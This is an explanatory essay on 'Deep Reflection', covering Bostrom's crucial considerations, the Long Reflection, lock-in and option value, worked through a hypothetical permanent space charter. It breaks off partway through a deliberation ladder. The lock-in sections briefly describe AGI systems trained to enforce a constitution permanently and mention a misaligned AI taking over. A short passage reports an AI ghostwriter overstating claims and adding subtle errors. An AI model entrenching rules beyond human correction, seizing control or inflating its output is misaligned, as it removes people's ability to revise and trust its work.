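# Deep Reflection: examining crucial considerations before making irreversible choices

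## What Deep Reflection is and where the idea came from

Deep Reflection is a proposed process in which a society examines every consideration that could overturn its plans before it makes choices it cannot undo. The name comes from Jordan Arel, who writes about the long-term future on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. In his essay series *Building Cooperative Viatopia* (2025), he defines it as a comprehensive examination of such considerations to find a strategy for reaching the best achievable future, followed by carrying out that strategy. Arel expects it to be difficult both to get people to agree to reflect before they make large changes that are hard to reverse, and to get them to act afterwards on a strategy that many of them may not like.

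Suppose an international body must decide whether to approve a permanent charter for settling space beyond the solar system. The charter would determine who may claim which stars, which beings count as citizens, and who judges disputes, and no later assembly could amend it. The ships are nearly ready. Some members want to vote this year, while others first want to find out what they might have overlooked.

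### Crucial considerations

The cautious members are worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a crucial consideration. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at a conference in Oxford, explained the term with the example of a walker crossing a forest with a map and a compass. The walker wonders how much water to pour away, since its weight slows the journey but running out could end it. That is an ordinary consideration, and so is a slightly more accurate compass reading. Then the walker finds that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle may have turned by any amount and no longer indicates north. This discovery removes the reason for trusting any calculation made so far, though it doesn't show the walker which way to go.

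Informally, a crucial consideration is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a plan's direction rather than merely adjust it. Bostrom also defined it more strictly, as a consideration that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up.) The strict version assumes a fixed standard for judging everything and a plan for reaching a subgoal that is supposed to serve that standard. A crucial consideration changes how well the subgoal serves the standard without changing the standard itself. Bostrom offered this version for use within utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. For wider use he kept the informal wording, because a consideration might call utilitarianism itself into question.

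Suppose the body with the charter wants as much future well-being as possible and has made quick, orderly settlement its subgoal. If a study showed that neighbours quarrel less when their claims are ten light-years apart instead of eight, the body would amend the charter. An argument that most settlers will be digital minds, able to suffer but with no standing under the charter, could undermine the subgoal itself. Orderly settlement might then produce more misery than well-being, and settling quickly would make things worse.

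Bostrom also defined a "crucial consideration component" as an argument or datum that is not a crucial consideration by itself but has a fair chance of playing a central part in one. He warned that crucial considerations about the same goal can form a "deliberation ladder", in which each reverses the conclusion of the one before.

Arel uses "crucial consideration" more loosely, to mean any factor that could materially influence the value of the future and that people must understand to act correctly. He supposes there may be dozens of these, or more than a hundred. Many of them would count as mere adjustments by Bostrom's standard. Examining everything that could reverse a plan is demanding but has some limits, while Arel's broader definition may make the task endless.

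### The Long Reflection

The best-known proposal for setting aside time to deal with the hazard Bostrom described in his talk is the Long Reflection, a long and safe period in which humanity would work out what is of value before taking major irreversible steps. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea, most of which come from 2018 interviews with William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism.

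MacAskill began with the risk of moral error. Aristotle was very able and thought hard about ethics, yet he believed slavery was justified. People today probably hold some view that their descendants will find just as appalling, without knowing which one. MacAskill argued that, if so, it is very valuable to keep options open and learn more about morality before spreading any set of values across the galaxy. He imagined a society that had reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero and had far greater knowledge and technical power than ours, where perhaps ten billion people debated what the future should be for. He compared this to a person taking time to think before choosing a career.

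He wanted participants in the debate to fix as little as possible in advance, including their method of doing moral philosophy, and to start with improvements that people of nearly every moral view would welcome, such as better empirical knowledge and a greater ability to empathise. He hoped they would arrive at a goal that people with different values could share. He also allowed that some disagreements might never resolve, in which case civilisation could devote different parts of its resources to different ideals. AI systems might supply arguments, and perhaps even new moral experiences, but people would keep the final judgement, at least for a long time. He thought it reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it, although he has some sympathy with the idea that there are moral facts for it to find.

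The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, put the Long Reflection on its research agenda in 2019 and asked whether humanity is ever likely to be in a position that warrants such a period. The philosopher Toby Ord gave it a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). As quoted in *What is existential security?*, Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases: reaching existential security, the Long Reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that humanity has lowered the risk of extinction and of other disasters that would permanently destroy its prospects, and can keep that risk low.

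Ord's phases are less rigid than they sound. In the passages MichaelA quotes, the ultimate aim is a final answer to which kind of future is best, but humanity could act before completing that answer. It would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its aims before each bold step that might be irreversible. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue in the meantime, and Ord suggests bearing in mind the Renaissance, whose projects spanned centuries and many fields. On this reading, the charter body would postpone only the permanent vote and could still send out telescopes and improve its engines.

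Advocates have proposed that the reflection last anywhere from centuries to millions of years, according to *Long reflection*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry. The entry also records the objection that making humanity safe would itself require the kind of irreversible decision that the reflection is supposed to precede.

### Lock-in, path-dependence and option value

Deep Reflection is more than advice to think before acting because it rests on the claim that some choices cannot be revisited. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can, in practice, change some feature of the future, such as its values or institutions. Extinction is the clearest example. Lock-in can be deliberate or accidental, and it can be good, as a permanent end to slavery would be.

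Path-dependence is weaker than lock-in. Early choices make some later outcomes more likely but don't guarantee them. If the first ships all carry the same legal code, later colonies will probably copy it because copying is easy, but they could still write their own. If machines enforce the code and no one can switch them off, the colonies have reached lock-in.

Option value is the extra expected value of keeping a choice open so that people can use what they learn later. Imagine that the charter is equally likely to turn out 100 units better than staying at home or 100 units worse. Approving it now has an expected value of zero. If the body could wait, learn which is true, and approve the charter only if it is good, the expected value would be 50, from a half chance of 100 and a half chance of zero. Those 50 units are the option value, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay itself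 loses less than 50 units of value. This calculation assumes that waiting will produce the knowledge and that the body will still be able to reject the charter afterward, and defenders of reflection have to justify both assumptions.

### Arel's version and its stages

Arel (2025) first presented the idea as "Optimal Reflection" in *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, a draft he posted in June. He defines it as the process that best balances how feasible the reflection is, how good a strategy it would produce, and how far people could act on that strategy. One candidate is the Long Reflection. Another is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on those wishes where they agree. Arel also lists Good Reflective Governance, Owen Cotton-Barratt's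 idea of institutions that keep re-examining their own goals and methods. The category is wide enough to include a pause, a computation and a style of government, which have little in common except their purpose.

Arel divides the work into stages. Meta-reflection is research into how to design the later stages. Seed reflection is a process, or a state of humanity, that reliably grows into deep reflection. Deep reflection is the direct study of all crucial considerations and the development of a strategy. He adds "ongoing reflection", which examines considerations as they arise and may be an alternative to one grand inquiry. It makes sense to start small because few governments would agree to a full examination of humanity's purposes, but some might agree to a modest arrangement that tends to lead to one. For the charter, meta-reflection would study how the body ought to deliberate. Seed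 reflection might be a temporary treaty that postpones the vote and pays for inquiries. Deep reflection would examine everything that could show the charter to be a mistake, and what to do instead. Arel suggests something close to such a treaty, a ban on leaving the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until the reflection is complete.

In the June draft, "deep reflection" refers only to the last stage. By the essays of October 2025, "Deep Reflection" had come to mean any sufficiently thorough process, including the Long Reflection, whether it happens in a single period or through careful deliberation at every step.

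Most of the draft concerns whether work on reflection is worth as much as work to prevent extinction, for which AI safety research serves as a stand-in. Arel gives break-even figures. The two kinds of work are equally valuable if humanity has a 44% chance of avoiding extinction and a 33% chance of reflecting successfully, if success would make the future ten times as valuable, and if progress on each is equally easy. A short formula reproduces the result. Let *S* be the chance of survival, *R* the chance of successful reflection given survival, and *M* the factor by which success multiplies the future's value. The expected value of the future is then

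*S* × (1 + *R* × (*M* − 1)).

One more percentage point of *S* adds 0.01 × (1 + 0.33 × 9), or about 0.04, and one more point of *R* adds 0.01 × 0.44 × 9, also about 0.04. Even if *M* grows without limit, the ratio of reflection's value to survival's rises only to 0.44 to 0.33, or four to three, because a better future also makes survival worth more. The comparison therefore depends on which of the two chances is easier to raise. Arel relies heavily on how few people work on reflection: by his very rough estimate, at most 100, against 1,200 in AI safety. In his preliminary model, reflection work is plausibly five times as valuable at the margin. The head count is weak support for that result because it gives little idea of whether more people would make progress on the field's problems.

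### Viatopia, and a second meaning of the term

Arel equated his seed reflection with "viatopia", a term of MacAskill's that was already in circulation. MacAskill explained it at more length in *Viatopia* (January 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A viatopia is an intermediate state in which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill observes that people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up but can still see that they should climb to higher ground.

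MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two alternatives. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their designs repellent. Others distrust all such designs and prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has some sympathy with this second approach but doubts that it can cope with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Many huge problems would then come at once, and someone would have to rank them. A viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any long-term goal, such as material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war, along with forms of debate in which better arguments win over time. MacAskill calls this list provisional. He now treats the Long Reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia might look like.

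Viatopia is a condition of society, while Deep Reflection is something a society does. Arel values viatopia mainly as a way to reach Deep Reflection, since people might welcome abundance and good government for their own sake and start reflecting seriously later.

*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, whose author also works at Forethought, uses the term more narrowly. It starts from Ord's proposal and accepts that nobody is going to freeze progress for a thousand years. But it argues that once AI can do intellectual work in bulk, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in that thousand, and it calls this shorter period a Deep Reflection. The case for it resembles MacAskill's point about Aristotle. If people had settled the stars a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and if they had done so sixty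 years ago, they might have taken segregation. It would be odd if the present generation were the first with nothing to be ashamed of.

The essay does not mention Arel and credits the phrase only to "the cool kids". The two senses are easy to confuse, but they differ in how long reflection takes. In the blog's sense, Deep Reflection is quick, because the blogger expects AI to become very good at this kind of thinking. In Arel's sense, it may be quick or may last for centuries, so an argument that reflection would take little time supports only the blog's version.

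### How much has been written

Very little has been written under this name. Arel marked the June draft as being for review only and wrote that he did "not endorse any of the conclusions at present". Its only reply is an automatic summary. The longer work behind it, about 35,000 words, was still unfinished in October 2025, when he published his essay series for a competition. He says he produced the series in three days with an AI model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as ghostwriter, and that most of the ideas are his own. He also says he has corrected errors, some of them subtle, in the version he first submitted. He warns that others may remain, and that the model tended to call things "the best" or "the most important" without strong evidence. That is a reason to discount the superlatives and read the series for its definitions and arguments.

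The series page of *Building Cooperative Viatopia* still lacked two of the planned essays, one on a market mechanism and one on raising children. Arel's forum profile shows no comments on the four that did appear. The 2026 blog essay did get replies. One reader thought it might be self-parody. Another argued that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless they are checked against experience, so moral reflection should continue alongside expansion into space without delaying it much.

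The Long Reflection, an older idea, has had more attention. The EA Forum lists eighteen posts under that name, three of them by Arel. Some attack the idea, and others try to work out its details. Anyone testing the case for Deep Reflection has to draw mostly on that debate, and on research into decisions and moral disagreement by people who didn't know the term.

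## When a choice needs Deep Reflection rather than ordinary strategic planning

Most organisations already plan before they act, and this planning is far less demanding than Deep Reflection. The charter body, for example, must pass a budget every five years for its telescopes, engine tests and staff, and it prepares this budget much as a ministry or large firm would.

### The planning cycle

The members start from the mission in their founding treaty, which is to oversee space exploration safely and share what it finds. Staff then list what will probably change over the next five years, such as the price of launches. They draw up a few options, perhaps one with more telescopes and one with more engine tests, and estimate what each would cost and achieve. The members pick one and choose indicators to track it, such as the number of stars surveyed or the rate of engine failures. Each year they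 compare the indicators with the plan and adjust the budget. In the fifth year they review everything and begin again, usually with the same mission.

Members compare options and raise their hands in both the budget cycle and the charter vote, but only the charter vote requires them to question the mission. When they budget for a telescope, they may revise a target, but they don't have to ask whether exploring space is a good thing. In Deep Reflection they do, because the answer could reverse the decision. Budget planners can also stop at year five, since the next plan will cover anything later. The charter has no next plan, so members have to consider its effects for as long as they last.

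The speed of feedback differs just as much. A bad engine contract shows up in the failure rate within a year or two. A ship bound for a star a hundred light-years away takes more than a century to arrive, and its first report takes another century to come back. By then, many more ships will have left under the same charter. A wasteful budget loses at most five years' money, and the next budget can make up some of the loss, but for as long as a bad charter stays in force, it loses part of whatever the settlers could have made of their stars.

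Budget work also has an obvious end, when the treasurer needs a figure, but Deep Reflection has none because nobody can tick off considerations that nobody has thought of yet. That makes it a poor tool for most decisions, including routine purchases, which an organisation could never complete if it had to examine its ultimate purpose before each one.

### Why familiar goals hold fewer surprises

According to Bostrom, someone who wants a healthy family, a successful career and some relaxation will probably meet few crucial considerations, so ordinary plans can safely leave much unexamined. One reason is that billions of people have pursued these goals, tried many ways of reaching them and seen what happened. Evolution may also have fitted human wants to the opportunities people can use. And ordinary wants don't grow in proportion to what is available, since few parents would value a thousand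 children a thousand times as much as one.

A utilitarian who counts the whole future cares mostly about distant ages and civilisations unlike any so far, of which nobody has any experience. The goal is also hard to state, because in an infinite universe it is unclear how to add up well-being or how anyone could change the total. Bostrom also suspected that humanity is approaching a turning point, possibly the arrival of superintelligence. People may be close enough to it to see some of the forces that will shape the future, but still too far away to know what to do about them.

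He offered these as possible reasons and was making a comparison with an individual's life, but the point about experience extends easily to budgets. Public bodies have bought telescopes for generations and can look up one another's mistakes, whereas no one has ever written a constitution for other solar systems.

Bostrom's chess analogy shows what experience contributes. An ideal player would follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose a first move that leads to a win, but the possibilities multiply too quickly. Real players and chess programs instead look perhaps a dozen moves and replies ahead and score the resulting positions by a rule of thumb. The score counts the pieces, with a queen worth many pawns, and also reflects mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Human masters worked out these weights over many games, though a machine can learn them too. Economists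 similarly judge a policy by its effect on output, unemployment, equality and the environment, without claiming that these add up to moral goodness.

Strategic planning is this kind of limited search with a ready-made score. People can trust the score because they have played many games to the end. For the charter, the members would have to work out the score as well as search for moves, and they have no finished games to learn from. Bostrom's candidate for the utilitarian is "maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He called it a rule of thumb at best, and it could give the wrong answer if, for instance, there were a serious risk of a future much worse than extinction.

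He made a related point about indicators, which he called signposts. A useful signpost must be visible from afar, so that people can tell whether an action moves them towards it, and they must have good reason to believe that getting closer is an improvement. The number of engine failures meets both conditions, since anyone can count them and fewer is better. For the charter, the number of stars settled is just as easy to count, but part of what the members need to find out is whether more is better.

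A practical test of whether a choice needs Deep Reflection is whether people could correct a mistake after finding it. The mere possibility of having missed a crucial consideration can't be the test, because almost any act could conceal one. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. If the list's main long-run effect is to bring forward dangerous AI, it may have made the world worse in expectation.

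### Planning for many possible futures

Decision-making under deep uncertainty lies somewhere between the budget cycle and Deep Reflection. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out an influential version in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), written at the RAND Corporation. They call uncertainty "deep" when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely various conditions are, or how to value the outcomes.

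A conventional analyst makes a best forecast and looks for the plan that does best if the forecast is right. Lempert and his colleagues instead take a candidate plan, run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan to cope with those conditions, or add a warning sign that will prompt a change later, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any one of them.

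RAND researchers applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. The agency's plan did badly when rainfall declined, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. Its managers could see this weakness and discuss what to do about it without first agreeing on how likely these conditions were.

The charter body could use the same technique, varying the number of settlers, the speed of ships and the frequency of disputes to find where the charter fails. But if nobody included the suffering of digital minds among the outcomes to measure, the charter might pass ten thousand tests while producing misery in every one. Participants in such an exercise may bring several competing measures of success, which helps people with different values find a plan they can all accept. The analysts usually accept these measures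 without investigating whether they are the right ones. Plans that adapt to warning signs also assume that someone will still be able to change course, which the charter as drafted rules out.

This method is therefore enough for many hard decisions in which the facts are unclear but the aims are reasonably settled. When the aims are in doubt, it can still be used to test strategies developed through Deep Reflection.

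An organisation that is questioning its aims still needs something to work towards in the meantime. MacAskill proposes viatopia, which he prefers both to utopian designs and to solving urgent problems one at a time. In Forethought's essay on viatopia, he notes that the futurist Kevin Kelly calls the problem-by-problem approach "protopianism" and that the philosopher Karl Popper earlier called it "piecemeal engineering". Popper favoured small reforms because their mistakes are also small, and people can notice and correct them. His case for them depends on feedback, as the budget cycle does. But a list of urgent problems won't settle MacAskill's question of whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

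The draft charter is a utopian design because it settles the shape of a society before anyone has lived in it. To describe a viatopia instead, MacAskill borrows the idea of "primary goods" from the political philosopher John Rawls. These are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance and the ability to gain from trade. The charter body could promote these now and leave the stars unclaimed. But even this list is open to dispute. Bostrom found it very difficult to say whether faster economic growth is good or bad for the long-term future, and abundance would also make it cheaper to build the ships.

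### What it means for a choice to be irreversible

If the members are going to use reversibility to distinguish the charter from the budget, they need to know what they mean by it, because people call a choice irreversible for at least three different reasons.

A change is physically irreversible when nothing anyone could do would restore what was there before. Extinction is irreversible in this sense, and so, in practice, is the spread of knowledge. Arel gives the example of a new technology that spreads through society and that people can't be made to forget. Even in these cases, we need to specify exactly what is lost, because human extinction might not permanently end civilisation on Earth. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance that another species would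 eventually build a civilisation.

In other cases reversal is possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. *What is lock in*, an online survey of the concept, includes vendor lock-in, the economics term for a customer staying with a supplier because switching would be too expensive. Colonies that had divided their land under the charter for a thousand years could cancel every title and start again, but they might have to fight a war to do it. The difficulty is a matter of degree and can change. Better technology may make a reversal easier, while each year of building on an arrangement tends to make it harder.

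The third possibility is that people could reverse the choice without giving up too much, but never will, because they no longer want to. MacAskill regards this as one of the central cases. Rulers who shape a society to their liking may be free to change it but keep it as it is, so a definition of lock-in that covers only cases where something prevents change would leave them out. This kind of lock-in can also be hard for people living under it to detect, since nobody complains.

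*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, offers a definition that covers all three. The paper studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, might make institutions last. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A locked-in feature can keep changing. For example, a society whose economy could only swing between boom and bust would count.

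MacAskill accepts this definition and points out that it has no sharp boundary, since someone has to decide how much uncertainty is notable. Lock-in then means a high degree of predictable path-dependence. This helps with screening, because the charter body can ask how far the vote would narrow the range of likely futures without having to prove that it would leave exactly one.

### What could hold a choice in place

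Founders have often tried to bind their descendants, and MacAskill gives two reasons why they have mostly failed. First, they died, could not determine their successors' values, and left institutions that drifted from their purposes. Second, new inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals kept upsetting their plans. He describes seven developments that could remove one or the other of these obstacles.

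Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worked out the example of AGI-run institutions at length, and Forethought summarises how one might operate. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and to aim to enforce it. The power puts the AGI in charge of the country, or designs every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. From time to time it loads the original version to check whether the working versions have drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Rival states could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way.

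Such an institution needs a reliable method of alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend), control of any force that could overthrow it, and a steady supply of energy and hardware. A treaty between rivals would require each to verify the goals of the other's AI systems, which would take a much better understanding of how AI works internally than anyone has now.

Very long lives would remove another obstacle. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of himself, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Even a ruler who lives for a million years might lose power or have a change of heart. Strong self-modification could prevent the change of heart. People who can edit their own minds might make themselves certain of a religion or permanently loyal to a party, and add a wish never to lose that loyalty. This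 affects the long-term future only if those people also hold power for a very long time. Social pressure might also lead people who aren't fanatics to make their disgust at some unpopular opinion permanent.

A regime could also design its successors by choosing the preferences of new AI systems, and eventually perhaps those of children. This would require precise control over what the new beings want, but not secret police, because no citizen would wish to rebel. MacAskill notes that this could happen without a dictator. Max Planck thought that science advances mainly because an older generation dies and a new one grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents could end it by making sure their children agree with them.

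The remaining developments protect whatever order is in place when they happen, good or bad, from disruption. If a civilisation discovers nearly everything there is to discover, new inventions will stop disrupting it, and good forecasting will help its leaders avoid blunders. A global concentration of power would remove foreign rivals, though the rulers would still have to deal with rivals at home. MacAskill doesn't think even a world dictatorship would make lock-in certain, since the dictator might step down or reconsider. But he thinks it would make extensive reflection less likely, because a dictator need not listen to opposing arguments. He also expects the results to be especially bad, since people who fight their way to such a position are more likely than most to be cruel.

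The last of the seven, defence-dominance, matters most for the charter. It means territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defenders of a star system keep their advantage even after the best weapons have been invented, the first owners can keep their stars indefinitely. The rule for handing out stars would then have lasting effects under any government. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the start, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A more principled scheme would perpetuate any mistake in its principles. The opportunity to claim stars could also come suddenly. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast craft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

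These developments are more dangerous in combination because each guards against a threat that the other leaves open. The charter's drafters have AGI to enforce its rules, which protects it against revolution, and distances between stars that discourage invasion.

### Could anything really last that long?

MacAskill argues that civilisation could stop changing, even though it has been in constant flux so far. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot, but this shows only that past change doesn't guarantee future change. His better argument is that much of the past change had identifiable causes, such as death and invention, and that technology may remove them. Someone who rejects this argument should be able to name a cause of change that would remain.

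In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could shape the far future. He described his treatment of it as hand-wavy and noted that he had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, filled much of that gap the following year, but it covers whether lock-in is feasible, not how likely it is. It also assumes that people can solve alignment given enough time and effort. If they can't, nobody will be able to run a constitution in the way described, although a misaligned AI that took over might produce a lasting outcome of its own.

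In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson (2022) objects that the idea of value lock-in conflates two processes, a stable power taking over and competition selecting some values over others. He also thinks ordinary drift can be irreversible. A treaty that limits the power of any one group might prevent a takeover, but it could leave competition free to spread the values of the fastest settlers. The charter body would have to guard against both processes, so a screening test would need to look for competitive selection as well as would-be dictators.

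Lock-in may also be possible but require sacrifices that nobody wants to make. A regime could try to keep its values fixed by banning any reasoning that might change people's minds, but it would give up a great deal of knowledge and wealth. This is a good reason to doubt the crudest forms of lock-in. It is a weaker reason to doubt lock-in through defence-dominance, where the owners of a star system only have to keep what they already have.

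MacAskill gives plenty of examples of leaders who tried to settle a society's religion. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I banned Mass and punished people who stayed away from Anglican services. Mary's settlement barely outlived her, so the English case also shows that such attempts can fail.

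MacAskill also suggests that permanent power is not too remote to worry about, because rulers could pass the point of no return before anyone has the technology for indefinite control. In what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on.

Longer terms aren't enough for this. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of still being in power after ten periods, or a little over ten thousand years, is about 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If it instead halves its risk of losing power each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of surviving every period stays above 80%, however many there are. Escape velocity requires the risks to shrink fast enough that they add up to a modest total. Each of MacAskill's mechanisms might shrink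 them, but he has not shown that any real government could keep doing so.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and a reader could reasonably halve the estimate. Even half would be far more than enough to make the question relevant to a permanent charter for other solar systems, because the charter's purpose is to prevent later change.

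### A screening list

The charter body can turn all this into a few questions to ask about any proposal before deciding how to examine it.

| Question | Permanent space charter | Five-year budget |
|---|---|---|
| Could people later undo it, at a price they could pay? | No. It bars amendment, and settled colonies would resist redistribution. | Yes. Members can move money each year. |
| Would they still want to undo it if it proved bad? | Doubtful. Settlers may grow up, or be designed, to approve of it. | Yes. The members answer to governments that want value for money. |
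| What would hold it in place? | Machine enforcement and stars that are hard to attack. | Habit and some signed contracts. |
| Will results arrive in time to correct mistakes? | No. The first reports take centuries. | Mostly, within a year or two. |
| Have people tried many similar things? | No. | Yes. |
| Could a plausible argument about goals reverse the verdict? | Yes, for instance one about the standing of digital minds. | Unlikely within the mission. |

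Deep Reflection is for choices that are hard to undo and rest on aims that could be mistaken, especially when experience will come too late to help. A choice that people can and will undo with bearable losses seldom needs it, however strange the choice is, because trying it may be the quickest way to learn. If a choice is hard to undo but everyone agrees on its purpose, the members can use the RAND method to test it across many possible futures.

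The members should ask these questions about each item in a proposal, since an otherwise routine one can include an irreversible commitment. Most of the five-year budget passes easily. But suppose one line pays for a probe that will land on a distant planet, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. The amount may be small, and the members can cancel next year's payment, but they can't recall the probe. That line therefore needs Deep Reflection, as the charter does.

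## How to search for crucial considerations

Once the charter body knows which proposals to examine, it has to find the arguments that might overturn them. Bostrom admitted in his 2014 talk that he had no crisp answer to how people should look for undiscovered considerations. He recommended more analysis to find them and piece them together. The body could organise that analysis in five steps, using his concepts and some of Arel's.

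### An order for the search

The members first write down their goal and the subgoals they expect to serve it. The goal might be as much well-being as possible over the long run, and the subgoals might be quick settlement, orderly claims and permanent rules. If they write down only "approve the charter", they won't know whether a later objection is to their goal or to one of the subgoals.

They then take the subgoals one at a time and ask what would have to be true for each to do more harm than good, often called reversing its sign. For example, making rules permanent helps if the rules are good, but permanence is the worst feature of bad rules. Asking for "concerns" is too weak, because people tend to raise problems that an amendment could fix, such as the spacing between claims.

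The third step is to sort the answers. Arel lists four kinds of crucial consideration, and the charter raises questions of each kind.

| Kind | What it concerns | A question about the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | What matters morally, and how much | Should digital minds have the same standing as humans? |
| Empirical | What would actually happen | Could an attacker ever take a settled star system? |
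| Strategic | How to act when others are acting too | Will states outside the body launch first if it waits? |
| Epistemic | How people find out what is true | Do all the body's advisers earn their living from the ships? |

Sorting the questions reveals gaps, though it doesn't answer them. If a body's list has thirty empirical entries and no epistemic ones, it has probably consulted only engineers. Some entries also need splitting. For example, whether the charter would cause suffering among digital minds depends on how those minds work and on what counts as suffering, and the people who can answer one part may know little about the other.

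Some findings won't reverse a decision by themselves. Bostrom calls these "crucial consideration components", and the members should keep them on a separate list and look for combinations. Suppose one member notes that a digital mind can copy itself in seconds, and another that the charter allots stars by population. Together, these facts mean that whoever copies fastest will get most of the stars. Someone has to reread the list whenever it grows, which soon becomes laborious because twenty components already make 190 pairs.

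Finally, the members repeat the exercise with people who start from different assumptions. These people can work from the existing list, since it is much easier to correct a flawed model than to build a new one. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how one forecaster can borrow the structure of another's reasoning and put in different probabilities to see how the result changes. The charter body might give its list to a religious order and to a government that owns no ships, and ask each what is missing.

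### The nanotechnology ladder

Bostrom showed how far this questioning can go with a deliberation ladder about funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He took parts of the ladder from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. He called the technology "X-Tech" on his slides because the same pattern could fit other technologies.

The ladder starts with the benefits of nanotechnology, which could improve medicine and manufacturing and provide clean energy, so we should fund it. Then someone points out that it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's survival. The possible loss is much larger than the gain, so the conclusion becomes that we should not fund it.

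But refusing to fund nanotechnology helps only if it prevents the technology from being developed. If nanotechnology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it eventually, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it instead. Since the choice is about who develops it, we should fund it after all.

The fourth consideration, that the responsible developers are already ahead, changes the answer back to no. They will probably develop the technology first without more money, so extra funding would only make it arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare for the dangers.

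Drexler's argument reverses that concern about time. Hardly anyone is preparing, and people will start in earnest only when a massive project is under way. A project that starts early takes longer because it begins from a lower level of technology. Suppose a project launched today would take twenty years, while one launched fifteen years from now would take eight. The early project would deliver nanotechnology three years sooner, but people would have twenty years of serious preparation instead of eight. On this argument, we should launch as soon as we can.

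The sixth rung brings in other technologies. If superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance came before nanotechnology, it might reduce nanotechnology's risks. Each would bring grave risks of its own, but humanity would have to face those in either order, and having nanotechnology first would not reduce them. So it would be better for nanotechnology to come later, and we should oppose the funding. This argument depends on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If humanity could avoid superintelligence altogether, the argument would be much weaker.

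The last consideration concerns the people giving the advice. If they oppose the funding, nanotechnologists will dislike them and other scientists may think them hostile to science. They are a small group with little influence on national budgets and would achieve more by staying on good terms with researchers and suggesting safeguards, so they should not oppose the funding. This only partly returns to the first verdict, because the advisers can keep quiet about a budget without wanting it to grow.

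Every reversal exposes an unexamined assumption in the previous argument. People had overlooked a consequence, or hadn't asked what would happen without them or exactly what their money would change. Later they overlooked how others would respond, which technologies would arrive first, and how taking a stand would affect their influence. The charter body can check each of its subgoals for the same oversights.

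The ladder can make weak arguments look stronger than they are, because each argument gets one rung and one verdict, however small its effect. Bostrom didn't estimate how large any of the effects would be. If people start preparing somewhat late, for example, Drexler's point would weaken the case for delay without reversing it. Deciding how far a new argument should change one's view is a separate problem that a ladder can't solve.

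### A ladder for the charter

The charter body could build a ladder of its own about whether to approve the charter this year.

1. Approve it. The ships are nearly ready, and without agreed rules the first crews will take whatever they can reach. If star systems are easy to defend, they may keep it indefinitely.
2. Reject it. Most settlers will probably be digital minds, and the charter gives them no standing. Permanent order could mean permanent misery for most of the population.
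3. Approve it. The body doesn't control every launch site. If it votes no, other states will send ships under codes that protect digital minds no better and don't even forbid war.
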